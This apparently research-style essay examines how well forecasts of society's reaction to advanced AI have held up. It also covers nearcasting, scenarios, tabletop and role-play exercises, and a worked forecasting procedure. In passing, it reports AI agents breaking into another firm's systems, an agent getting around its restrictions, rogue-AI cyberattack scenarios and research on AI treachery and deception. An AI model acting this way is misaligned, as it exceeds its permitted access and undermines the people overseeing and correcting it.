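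President Trump preferred voluntary action. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. The next day an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating leading AI companies.

### How much the incidents caused

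Some of these efforts had begun before the July breach. The trade commission's inquiry reportedly started before OpenAI's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require audits and incident reports and let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model, grew out of a draft published in June. The Kill Switch Act probably drew on earlier work too, because two days is very little time to settle cost thresholds and daily fines.

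The breach may have mattered most by moving existing proposals up the agenda. If so, its effect depended on how prepared legislators and officials already were. In 2022, fewer legislators had a bill ready and fewer officials knew what an AI agent was, so a forecaster can't assume that the same breach would get the same reaction whenever it happened.

The midterm elections in November also increased the pressure on Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, though the question combined the two issues. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, but they may have been thinking of electricity bills or water. These results may partly support Yudkowsky's prediction that public alarm would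 focus on relatively trivial dangers.

An unrelated scandal then changed the agenda. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how questions about the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and the company's sales to China strengthened a bipartisan push for tighter export controls. Tighter controls could slow Chinese AI development considerably. Nobody making predictions from 2013 to 2023 could have foreseen this cause, although a general expectation of American rivalry with China would have suggested the result.

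### Washington and Beijing

Miller had feared that the United States and China would race whatever the danger. In late September 2026, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. (Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so his administration uses the new one for AI of every kind.)

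Before Trump's visit to China in November, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aims of the talks were to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the visit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting mentioned this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the Asia-Pacific summit on the same trip, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

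Miller's fear has therefore proved too simple so far. Both governments want to win, but they have agreed to talk about the danger, though not to slow down. In Miller's model, each country chooses between going fast and going slowly, and a telephone line between them doesn't change which choice is better for it. The line could still prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

### How the predictions have done

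A prediction can be right about how much attention AI gets but wrong about what people do, so the table scores each claim separately, as of early December 2026.

| Prediction | Test | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for hope, 2013: visible signals come before human-level AI | Leaders and experts see signs in advance | Right |
| Argument for hope, 2013: leaders then take safety measures | Companies and governments act | Partly right |
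| Argument for hope, 2013: those measures suffice | AI causes no catastrophe | Undecided |
| Yudkowsky, 2017: no agreed sign that AGI is near | Experts still disagree about timing | Right so far |
| Yudkowsky, 2017: heads of research groups still dismiss fears of extinction | Their public statements | Mostly wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2017: any panic is unrelated to real progress | What set off public alarm | Mostly wrong |
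| Hobbhahn, 2022: people forget AI incidents within days | Attention after an incident | Wrong for 2026; undecided for the 2030s |
| Hobbhahn, 2022: no major law follows an incident | New federal law | Right so far, but early |
| Schubert, 2022: AI incidents alarm people more than oil spills do | Attention after an incident | Right so far |
| Barnett, 2023: regulation tightens as AI improves | Federal and state rules | Wrong federally in 2025; right in some states |
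| Barnett, 2023: US rules on deception before 2035 (60–90%) | The conditions he posted | Undecided |

The pessimists were least accurate about attention. In late November, four months after the breach, Lieu was still campaigning for his bill, and House members had just formed a cross-party group that plans to investigate AI incidents and advise Congress on them. Hobbhahn might answer that the incidents he describes happen in the 2030s, when people may have grown used to smaller failures.

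Yudkowsky's essay is harder to score because it linked two predictions, and the first has held up better than the second. He predicted that experts would not agree that AGI was near, and they still do not. He also thought that without such agreement people would remain afraid of looking foolish if they acted. But in 2026 members of Congress proposed banning superintelligence, and in November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned publicly about losing control of it. Evidently many people are now willing to say that AI may be dangerous without waiting for experts to agree. Yann LeCun, however, kept dismissing the danger while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, much as Yudkowsky predicted.

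The essay may even have become slightly less accurate because people read it. One reader commented that he had been waiting for warning signs and would now stop waiting. We can't tell how many others reacted the same way, or whether any of them later influenced a company or a government.

OpenAI paused some of its work without waiting for a treaty or for every rival to do the same, which is more voluntary action than the race arguments implied. This isn't strong evidence against those arguments, since a two-week pause sets a company back much less than a two-year one. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm's systems also has selfish reasons to pause, including lawsuits and angry customers. Economic incentives, which Christiano expected would push developers to fix control problems, explain these events at least as well as altruism does.

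On binding federal law, the pessimists are ahead. Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models by the beginning of December. But four months is too short a time to conclude much. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, and Congress took until August 1990, almost seventeen months, to produce the Oil Pollution Act. If AI legislation took as long after the July breach, it would arrive in December 2027. (The example is also awkward for Hobbhahn's comparison with oil spills.)

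A new federal law could weaken the existing rules. The FRONTIER Act, as first introduced, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, now wants it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The other sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to her changes. Scoring Barnett's forecast only by whether Congress had passed an AI law would miss whether that law strengthened or weakened the rules.

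Nobody has shown that any of these reactions made a catastrophe less likely. OpenAI tightened its controls in August, and in September another agent got around its restrictions, though the company caught it. AI also kept improving during those months, so the danger could have grown even if every precaution helped. The last step of Muehlhauser's argument for hope is that safety measures will be enough, while Dai feared that the scramble would come too late. Both claims are therefore as open as they were in 2013.

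### What a few years can tell us

An unresolved forecast can look more doubtful than it is. Take the middle of Barnett's range, 75%, and suppose that the chance of a suitable rule was the same in each of the roughly eleven years from his forecast to 2035. Three of those years have passed. The probability of seeing no rule by now would have been

$$0.25^{3/11} \approx 0.69$$

A sceptic who gave only a 10% chance of a rule by 2035 would have put the chance of three years without one at $0.9^{3/11}$, or about 0.97. Someone who thought in 2023 that Barnett and the sceptic were equally likely to be right should now give Barnett 41%, a small drop after three years without a rule. Barnett's own figures still imply a 64% chance of one before 2035. The calculation treats every year alike, but a rule may well be more likely in the year after a midterm election in which AI was a major issue than it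 was in 2024.

The clearer errors went in both directions. Yudkowsky and Hobbhahn underestimated how much attention society would pay to AI, and Barnett did not foresee that the federal government would soon drop the rules that had encouraged him. Most of the underestimation seems to have come from misreading people as they already were. The public that noticed ChatGPT in 2023 was nearly the same public that Hobbhahn had in mind in December 2022. Yudkowsky wrote five years earlier, but many of the same people led the field, and he misjudged what they would say once they saw AI that could hold a conversation. By contrast, Biden's order ended because of a later change, when voters elected a different president.

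We can learn little from this record about the errors that slow social change would cause, because society has changed so little since 2022. There has been hardly any cohort replacement, private companies still lead AI development, and Altman and Amodei still run two of the most important ones. If forecasters made these mistakes about a society they lived in, we shouldn't expect them to do better with the society of 2050, but we can't tell from these errors how much worse they would do.

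The predictions are also too few and too similar to be used to estimate an error rate. Nearly all of them come from one small community whose members read and answered one another. Muehlhauser admitted that his collection had a local bias, and any list of predictions that people still remember is also biased towards bold ones. Hardly anyone would have quoted a 2017 prediction that politicians would hold hearings about AI, propose many bills and pass few of them, even though it would have been very accurate.

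No one in 2026 had to react to a superintelligence either, and the people who reacted to AI believed, correctly, that they still had time. OpenAI could investigate its agents, publish what it learned and stop the training run. Companies could pause for weeks and expect to be in much the same position afterwards. Politicians could wait for the next session of Congress.

The next tests of these predictions will come soon after the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a safety law, they would need at least 31 Republican votes in a full House and 11 in a full Senate to override him. A law that only required companies to publish their safety plans would fit Hobbhahn's and Barnett's predictions about equally well. It would be strong evidence for Barnett's if Congress required companies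 to test their most powerful models for deception and let an agency act on the results.

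## Scenarios and role-play exercises

The people who reacted to AI between 2022 and 2026 lived in much the same society as those who predicted their reactions. To predict reactions in a society that has changed more, a forecaster has to reason about conditions she can't observe. She can look for conclusions that would hold in many futures. She can list particular changes and check her reasoning against each. Or she can work out what would happen if society stayed as it is, then correct the answer.

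### Conclusions that hold across many futures

In a 2020 piece about the world before AGI, Kokotajlo said he usually reasoned in general terms and hoped his conclusions would hold whatever happened. One such conclusion might be that governments will want to know what a rival's AI can do, which should be true under almost any president or party, and in 2050 as well as 2027.

Knowing that a government will want information about its rival's AI is of little help in predicting what it will do, because it could propose mutual inspections or send spies. A more specific prediction would be more useful to a planner, but it would also be wrong in more possible futures.

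People can also mistake a claim about the present for a general one. For example, "a company will switch off a product that has killed people" seems true in any century, but it could easily be false if hospitals depended on the product so heavily that switching it off would kill more patients than leaving it on. Reasoning in general terms doesn't prompt a forecaster to think of such hospitals, so she can easily miss the exception.

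### Kokotajlo's list

Kokotajlo's list of possible changes before AGI can supply such prompts. He gathered ideas by brainstorming, asking other people and reading existing lists of emerging technologies, then kept the 47 that seemed plausible and likely to matter for AI safety or policy, in six loose groups. The table gives one from each group and compares it with the world in early December 2026.

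| Group | One possibility on the list | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to AI | A few countries restrict AI research by controlling chips | Partly: the US limits chip sales to China |
| Technical tools | Software that completes code makes programmers far more productive | Coding agents are common, but people dispute the gain |
| Human effectiveness | Propaganda and deepfakes make it harder to agree on the truth | Unclear, for lack of good measurements |
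| Attitudes toward AGI | A demonstration or accident raises public attention | Yes |
| Precursors to AGI | Faster automation causes social upheaval | Not so far |
| Shifts in the balance of power | Governments nationalise and merge AI companies | No |

Counting the hits on Kokotajlo's list tells us little, because he erred on the side of including things and set no dates. He gave default probabilities, but he spent only a few seconds on each and told readers not to take them seriously. We learn more by looking for important developments that the list left out. The July breach fits one of its entries, a convincing real-world failure of AI alignment, though people disagree about how convincing it was. But the list has no entry for local opposition to data centres, which became an issue in the 2026 elections, six years after he made it. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its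 own predictions, predicted in 2025, only a year ahead, that this opposition would sway some of those elections, and later gave itself partial credit.

Kokotajlo and his colleague Asya Bergal also built a random generator to go with the list. The user enters the probability that each possibility will happen, in a way that matters, before advanced AI arrives, and the generator draws one future at random. Kokotajlo wanted the draw to be random because people who imagine a future tend to pick an ending and fill in events to justify it, and because he doubted that anyone can choose randomly in their head. He once decided that his probabilities were too high after the generator kept producing futures he found too crazy.

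The generator gives some idea of how unlikely it is that nothing on the list happens. If each of the 47 possibilities has a probability $q$ and they are independent, the chance of a future with none of them is

$$(1-q)^{47}$$

This is about 9% if $q$ is 5%, and about 1 in 36,000 if $q$ is 20%. So someone who doubts each item on the list should still expect at least one to happen. This supports premise 2, that society will change before superintelligence arrives, although many of the changes would not affect a given reaction.

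The generator draws each possibility independently, even though some are related. It can draw a future in which computer hardware both improves dramatically and stagnates. It also makes some combinations too rare. If there is a 10% chance of a major war and a 10% chance that somebody destroys an important chip factory, the generator would combine the two in 1% of futures. But if half of such wars would destroy a factory, the right figure is 5%. Users have to correct for this themselves, by redrawing futures that seem silly or flipping a coin between two contradictory events.

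Kokotajlo suggested a stepwise version that mostly avoids the problem. The user enters probabilities for only the first five years, draws a future, and writes down what happened. She then revises the probabilities to reflect those events before drawing the next five years, so a war in one period can make a chip shortage more likely in the next. Kokotajlo used separate random draws to decide whether AGI arrived each year.

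In his own trial run, AGI arrived in 2029. By 2025, about ten million Americans had lost driving jobs to self-driving vehicles, and over the following years these losses led to a strong movement to ban or restrict AI. In reality, many Americans did want to restrict AI by 2026, but driving jobs had not collapsed. A reaction with several possible causes may be easier to predict than any one of its causes, though a single random story is hardly evidence for this. The story was less accurate about party politics. In the story, AI safety became part of a culture war, but the main safety bills of 2026 had sponsors from both parties.

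### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky proposed another method in 2022, which he called nearcasting. A nearcaster asks what people should do about transformative AI if it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. In the notation used earlier, she estimates $P(R \mid s_0)$ and acknowledges that it isn't $P(R)$.

Karnofsky's nearcast follows a fictional company, Magma, which has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. AI has many new commercial uses, but economic growth is still fairly normal and researchers understand little of what happens inside a model. Magma can delay releasing a system by 6 to 24 months to make it safer without expecting a rival to release a less safe one first. Karnofsky conceded that a world this ordinary so close to transformative AI implies a very fast takeoff, probably faster than the real one will be.

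He thought nearcasting was worthwhile partly because it gives people a starting point. They can decide what they would do in today's world, then ask which expected changes would alter that decision. He also argued that nearcasts focus on the cases with the highest stakes. If transformative AI comes soon, the world will have changed least and people will have little time to think once events begin, so thinking done beforehand will be especially valuable.

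Karnofsky's remaining reason was that people could repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their answers change. We can already try this with Magma. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the leading American AI companies were only zero to two months apart. Someone writing the same nearcast now couldn't assume that Magma's lead would give it 6 to 24 months. They would have to assume instead that its closest competitors were about as cautious as Magma, an alternative Karnofsky had allowed. Whether Magma's managers could risk waiting would then depend on what they believed about other companies.

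Karnofsky acknowledged that people may be quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later, although he didn't think the evidence against long-range prediction was all that strong. He trusted predictions about what technology will make possible more than predictions about which products people will use or how they will live. Predictions about how a society will react seem closer to the second kind.

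One reader objected to the name "nearcasting", which Karnofsky had adapted from nowcasting, the practice of estimating things like who would win an election held today. The reader argued that nowcasters can soon check their work against results and have a record of success, while nearcasters have neither advantage, and proposed "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. Karnofsky had already written that repeating nearcasts wasn't a good way to learn, only better than most of what is available. Still, the reader had a point, because someone who sees a nearcast without its assumption could easily mistake it for a forecast.

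For an arrival in 2028, a careful nearcast may be close to the best forecast anyone can make. For an arrival in 2050, a forecaster would also need to go through the list of possible changes and ask whether each one would alter what Magma does.

### How detailed scenarios have fared

A scenario is a more ambitious way to describe a changed society, because it gives a whole story instead of separate claims. Kokotajlo published one called *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote down his best guess for the first year, continued from there to the next, and so on. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored 35 of its claims about 2022 to 2024:

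| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

This is impressive for a story in which Kokotajlo expected many details to be wrong. A story with 20 independent claims, each 90% likely, has only a 12% chance of coming true in full. The scores are rough, since the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. He had the impression that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society, but he didn't count them separately.

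Nardo (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, which reviewed the scenario in December and found that the technical forecasts had held up but most of the political and cultural ones had not. Kokotajlo correctly forecast that programs that predict text would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then teams of cooperating agents. But he also expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate systems for people of different ideologies, including one built by a coalition of Mormons. Neither happened on anything like the scale he described.

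Kokotajlo discussed these errors with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. In 2021 he saw technology companies as left-leaning and thought they were using moderation to influence public debate. He expected that AI would make them more effective at this and that conservatives would respond by building their own systems. Then such moderation became unfashionable, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some companies began to support Donald Trump. Kokotajlo had extended a trend that depended on who ran a few companies and what those people considered respectable, and both changed within five years. He remains unsure how wrong he was about propaganda, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

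Scenarios sometimes get technology wrong and social reactions right. Kokotajlo wrongly expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024. He correctly predicted American restrictions on chip sales to China, though he put them in 2024 instead of 2022. He also predicted that AI companies would train chatbots to give approved answers about their own feelings after some had given embarrassing answers, and that safety researchers would invent situations in which AI could profit from treachery and then argue about the results. These reactions came from small groups with fairly obvious motives. His failed predictions about society depended more on popular culture and on which political side companies would take. A few examples can't prove that this difference is the reason, but it fits the pattern in nuclear forecasting, where analysts did better when they paid attention to motives.

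The later scenario *AI 2027* has been tested less on its predictions about society. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of progress from 65% to about 75% of the scenario's pace. But seven of the 15 numerical predictions they graded were about computing power, and none was about a law, a vote or a change in public opinion. The closest thing to a measured reaction was the money people spent on AI or invested in it. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. Good grades for 2025 are therefore weak evidence about the political events that the scenario places in 2026 and 2027.

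One of those events did not happen on schedule. The scenario had China bring its AI laboratories and computers under central control by the middle of 2026, but Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The scenario also has Chinese spies steal a powerful model from an American company. Kokotajlo defended this in conversation with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours by saying that industrial espionage happens all the time. That prediction may well hold up longer, since it requires only that China wants the model and that the company's security is too weak to prevent the theft.

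Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave their scenario, *AI 2027*, two endings, a race and a slowdown. They compared their task to predicting the course of a third world war, and hoped that concrete claims would let people see later who had been right. But the choice between racing and slowing down is one of the reactions planners most want to predict, and the scenario presents both options instead of a single prediction. Nardo sees this as part of a pattern in which forecasts become less precise as politics matters more, because nobody can answer political questions by extending a trend on a graph.

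People disagree about whether society is changing quickly enough for this to matter. In HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article based on reporting by The Guardian, the risk expert Malcolm Murray says enormous inertia in the real world will delay complete social change. If he is right, today's institutions will remain a useful guide for longer. Nardo thinks AI politics was dormant until mid-2026 and has only begun to change. The breach and the elections support Nardo's view of politics, but Murray could still be right about changes that take longer than an election, such as rebuilding hospitals and courts around AI.

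A famous scenario can also influence the events it describes. HotNews.ro reports that Vice President JD Vance mentioned *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI race with China. Officials may try to slow the race down if they read the story as a warning, or speed it up if they mainly notice that China steals the model.

Even a scenario with poor political forecasts can help its author think. Kokotajlo told Collier that he didn't think to ask how chatbots would come to talk about themselves until he reached that part of the story. He also said that writing a story in full can show that something he had dismissed is plausible, or that something he had expected doesn't make sense.

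### Predicting decisions by acting them out

A single author writing a scenario has to invent every side's decisions. Role-play gives each side to a different person, and there is some evidence that this makes predictions more accurate. The best-known comparison, published by Kesten Green in 2002, used six real conflicts, including a pay dispute between nurses and their managers and a protest by artists who had occupied a museum. Participants read a short, disguised description and had to say which of several decisions the two sides reached.

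Some participants used their own judgement. Game theorists could apply their theory of how rational opponents choose. In the role-play groups, each person received a part, such as a union official or a manager, and the group acted out the dispute. Green treated the group's decision as its forecast. Averaged over the six conflicts, unaided judgement was right 28% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the role-players 64%.

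Role-play might have helped simply because people considered the other side's point of view. Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested this in a 2011 study of nine conflicts. They asked people to think carefully about how each party would see the situation, but not to act it out. Students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of students who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

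The gap makes sense if the outcome depends on a series of moves. For example, a manager makes an offer, the nurses take it as an insult, and the manager must then decide whether to apologise or threaten them. Someone working alone has to imagine the whole sequence, and a mistake at any step affects everything that follows. Role-players only have to respond to what the other person has just said. They also have a part to play and an opponent, which the people who only imagined their reactions to racism lacked.

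There are good reasons to treat these figures with caution. Green ran many role-plays, but they covered only six conflicts, which he didn't choose at random. Even a win for role-play over unaided judgement in all six would happen by chance one time in 64 if the two methods were equally good on average. The game theorists' 37% came from a few specialists working from brief descriptions, and a longer analysis might have done better. The participants also chose from a list that included the right answer, and nobody can be sure that a list of possible reactions to superintelligence would include the right one.

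Most of the conflicts involved a few parties who wanted specific things from each other. They resemble a negotiation between two governments, or a board deciding whether to withdraw a product, much more than the reaction of 200 million people who read about an accident on their phones. A planner could reasonably use role-play to predict what officials will do once the public is angry, but would need surveys or past cases to estimate how angry the public will be.

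### Exercises about AI

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues about the arrival of advanced AI, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In these exercises, players take the roles of governments, companies and others and decide what to do as events unfold. The scenario also drew on trends, past forecasts and comments from more than 100 people, so even if all its predictions came true, that wouldn't show that the exercises had helped.

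Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game in which teams play the leaders of rival states and AI companies. They choose what to research, how much to spend on safety and whether to cooperate, while facilitators decide what follows. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues described what facilitators had noticed in 43 games over four years. Races between teams tended to make the situation unstable. Teams often reached international agreements but had difficulty making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

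The September 2026 agreement between Washington and Beijing to talk about AI, which didn't commit either of them to slow down, is at least consistent with those games. But the report is based on the experience of facilitators, who had designed or helped to run the game, and the game was meant to teach players about AI governance. The results also depend on the rules. If the rules reward the first team to build advanced AI, teams will probably race, and we would still have to find out whether the same rules apply in the real world.

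The research organisation RAND has run a series of exercises called "The Day After AGI", in which players act as the American president's senior national security advisers. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, they face deadly cyberattacks that appear to come from AI agents nobody controls. Players found it hard to choose a response, largely because the right one depended on who or what was behind the attacks. Retaliation might deter a hostile state but wouldn't stop a rogue AI, and shutting down networks could harm the people it was meant to protect. A single discussion of this kind can reveal that a government lacks a plan, but it can't show how often a government would make a particular choice. RAND uses such exercises to examine policy choices, not to forecast them.

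No human can properly play a superintelligent AI in any of these games, because an AI whose best moves a human could find wouldn't be superintelligent. The human players therefore react to something about as clever as the person running the game. That may be good enough for the first days after an accident, while people are reacting to deaths and headlines, but the game gets less realistic the longer the AI takes part.

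### Giving players a different society

Players also bring the values and institutions of the present into the game. Someone who plays the president in 2045 will usually think about Congress, television and donors as they are now. Holding more games with different people evens out the effect of an unusually timid or aggressive player, but even 43 games won't correct an assumption that every player shares, such as that a company may switch off its own AI whenever it likes.

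The organisers could brief players on a changed society. This should work best for changes to institutions. A player can easily follow a rule that an agency must suspend any AI system within 48 hours of a death. Changing what players care about will be harder. If the organisers tell a player that her character believes AI systems have rights, she may act like a caricature of an activist, much as people in the football experiment exaggerated a fan's feelings once they knew his team.

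It may be better to recruit players who already have the relevant values. People who already feel moral concern for AI could play the voters and judges of a society where that view is common. For a game set in 2050, organisers could recruit today's 18-year-olds. Their views may change, but some of them will be making the decisions by then.

If premise 3 is true and people today can't foresee how society will change, the person who writes the briefing can't know which society to describe. She can, however, write several briefings and assign them to groups at random. Suppose forty groups play the same AI accident. Half of the games include an agency that can ground AI systems. The public strongly supports AI rights in half of the games with an agency and half of those without. If nearly all the groups with an agency halt the AI and few of the others do, while support for AI rights makes no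 difference, the organisers have learned which change matters. They have also estimated some of the terms $P(R \mid s)$ that a forecast needs, without having to know which society will come about.

The results would be rough, because with ten groups for each combination, a gap of less than about 45 percentage points between two combinations could easily be chance. The organisers could also test beforehand whether briefings help people predict past decisions. They might disguise a real decision from a society with different values, such as one Eisenhower's government made about nuclear weapons in 1953, and give only half the groups a briefing on what people believed at the time. If the groups with a briefing predicted the decisions of several such societies no better than the groups without one, there would be little reason to trust a briefing about 2050.

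### A worked procedure

A forecaster without forty groups of players can still apply these ideas on paper. She starts by writing a prediction precise enough to score, such as this invented example: "If a company's AI agents disrupt hospitals and about 100 patients die, the company will stop the agents within a week and restart them within three months."

Next she lists the facts about today's society that the prediction depends on. She changes them one at a time and asks whether each half of the prediction still holds. The answers below are guesses, but they are easier to argue about than the original prediction.

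| Fact today | Change | Stopped within a week? | Running again within three months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private company runs the agents | The government runs them | Probably, perhaps in secret | Probably |
| The company can stop every copy | Some copies run on other people's computers | No | They never fully stopped |
| Hospitals can work without the agents | Hospitals depend on them | Unlikely | Most never stopped |
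| No agency can keep the agents out of use | An agency can | Yes | Doubtful |
| Rivals sell similar agents | The company has no rivals | Probably | Less certain |
| Few people object to switching off AI | Millions believe AI has rights | Probably, despite protests | Probably |

She can check some of the answers against evidence. For example, OpenAI decided to stop a training run in September 2026 after one of its agents got around restrictions. This supports the claim that a company will act quickly today, but only modestly, because stopping a training run was easier than withdrawing a product from hospitals. For the rows she finds hardest, she could ask a few people to act out the decision.

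A single new law could make the claim that the agents will be running again within three months false, so she can keep it only as a prediction for the next year or two and revisit it whenever Congress passes a law on AI. The claim about stopping them holds under four of the six changes. She can rewrite it without naming a company: "Whoever runs the agents will stop them within a week, if they can and if hospitals can manage without them." This claim is weaker than the original but much more likely to be true in 2045.

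If she needs a single probability, she has to estimate how likely the conditions are. Suppose she is 90% sure that the agents will stop if hospitals can manage without them and 30% sure if they can't, and she sees a 40% chance that hospitals will depend on them by then. Her forecast should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. (This leaves out the chance that nobody can stop every copy, which would lower it further.)

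She should also change some facts together, because Kokotajlo's generator mistakenly treated every change as separate. In a major war, the government might take over the agents and also need them to treat the wounded. It would then probably keep them running, even though government control alone made little difference. She only needs to test pairs that a single event could plausibly cause.

Her list will still leave out facts that she takes for granted. Reading someone else's list can help her find a few. For example, one of Kokotajlo's possibilities is that spies get better at stealing secrets faster than companies get better at keeping them. If that happened, criminals might have copies of the agents before the accident, and a promise by the company to switch off its own copies would no longer protect the hospitals.
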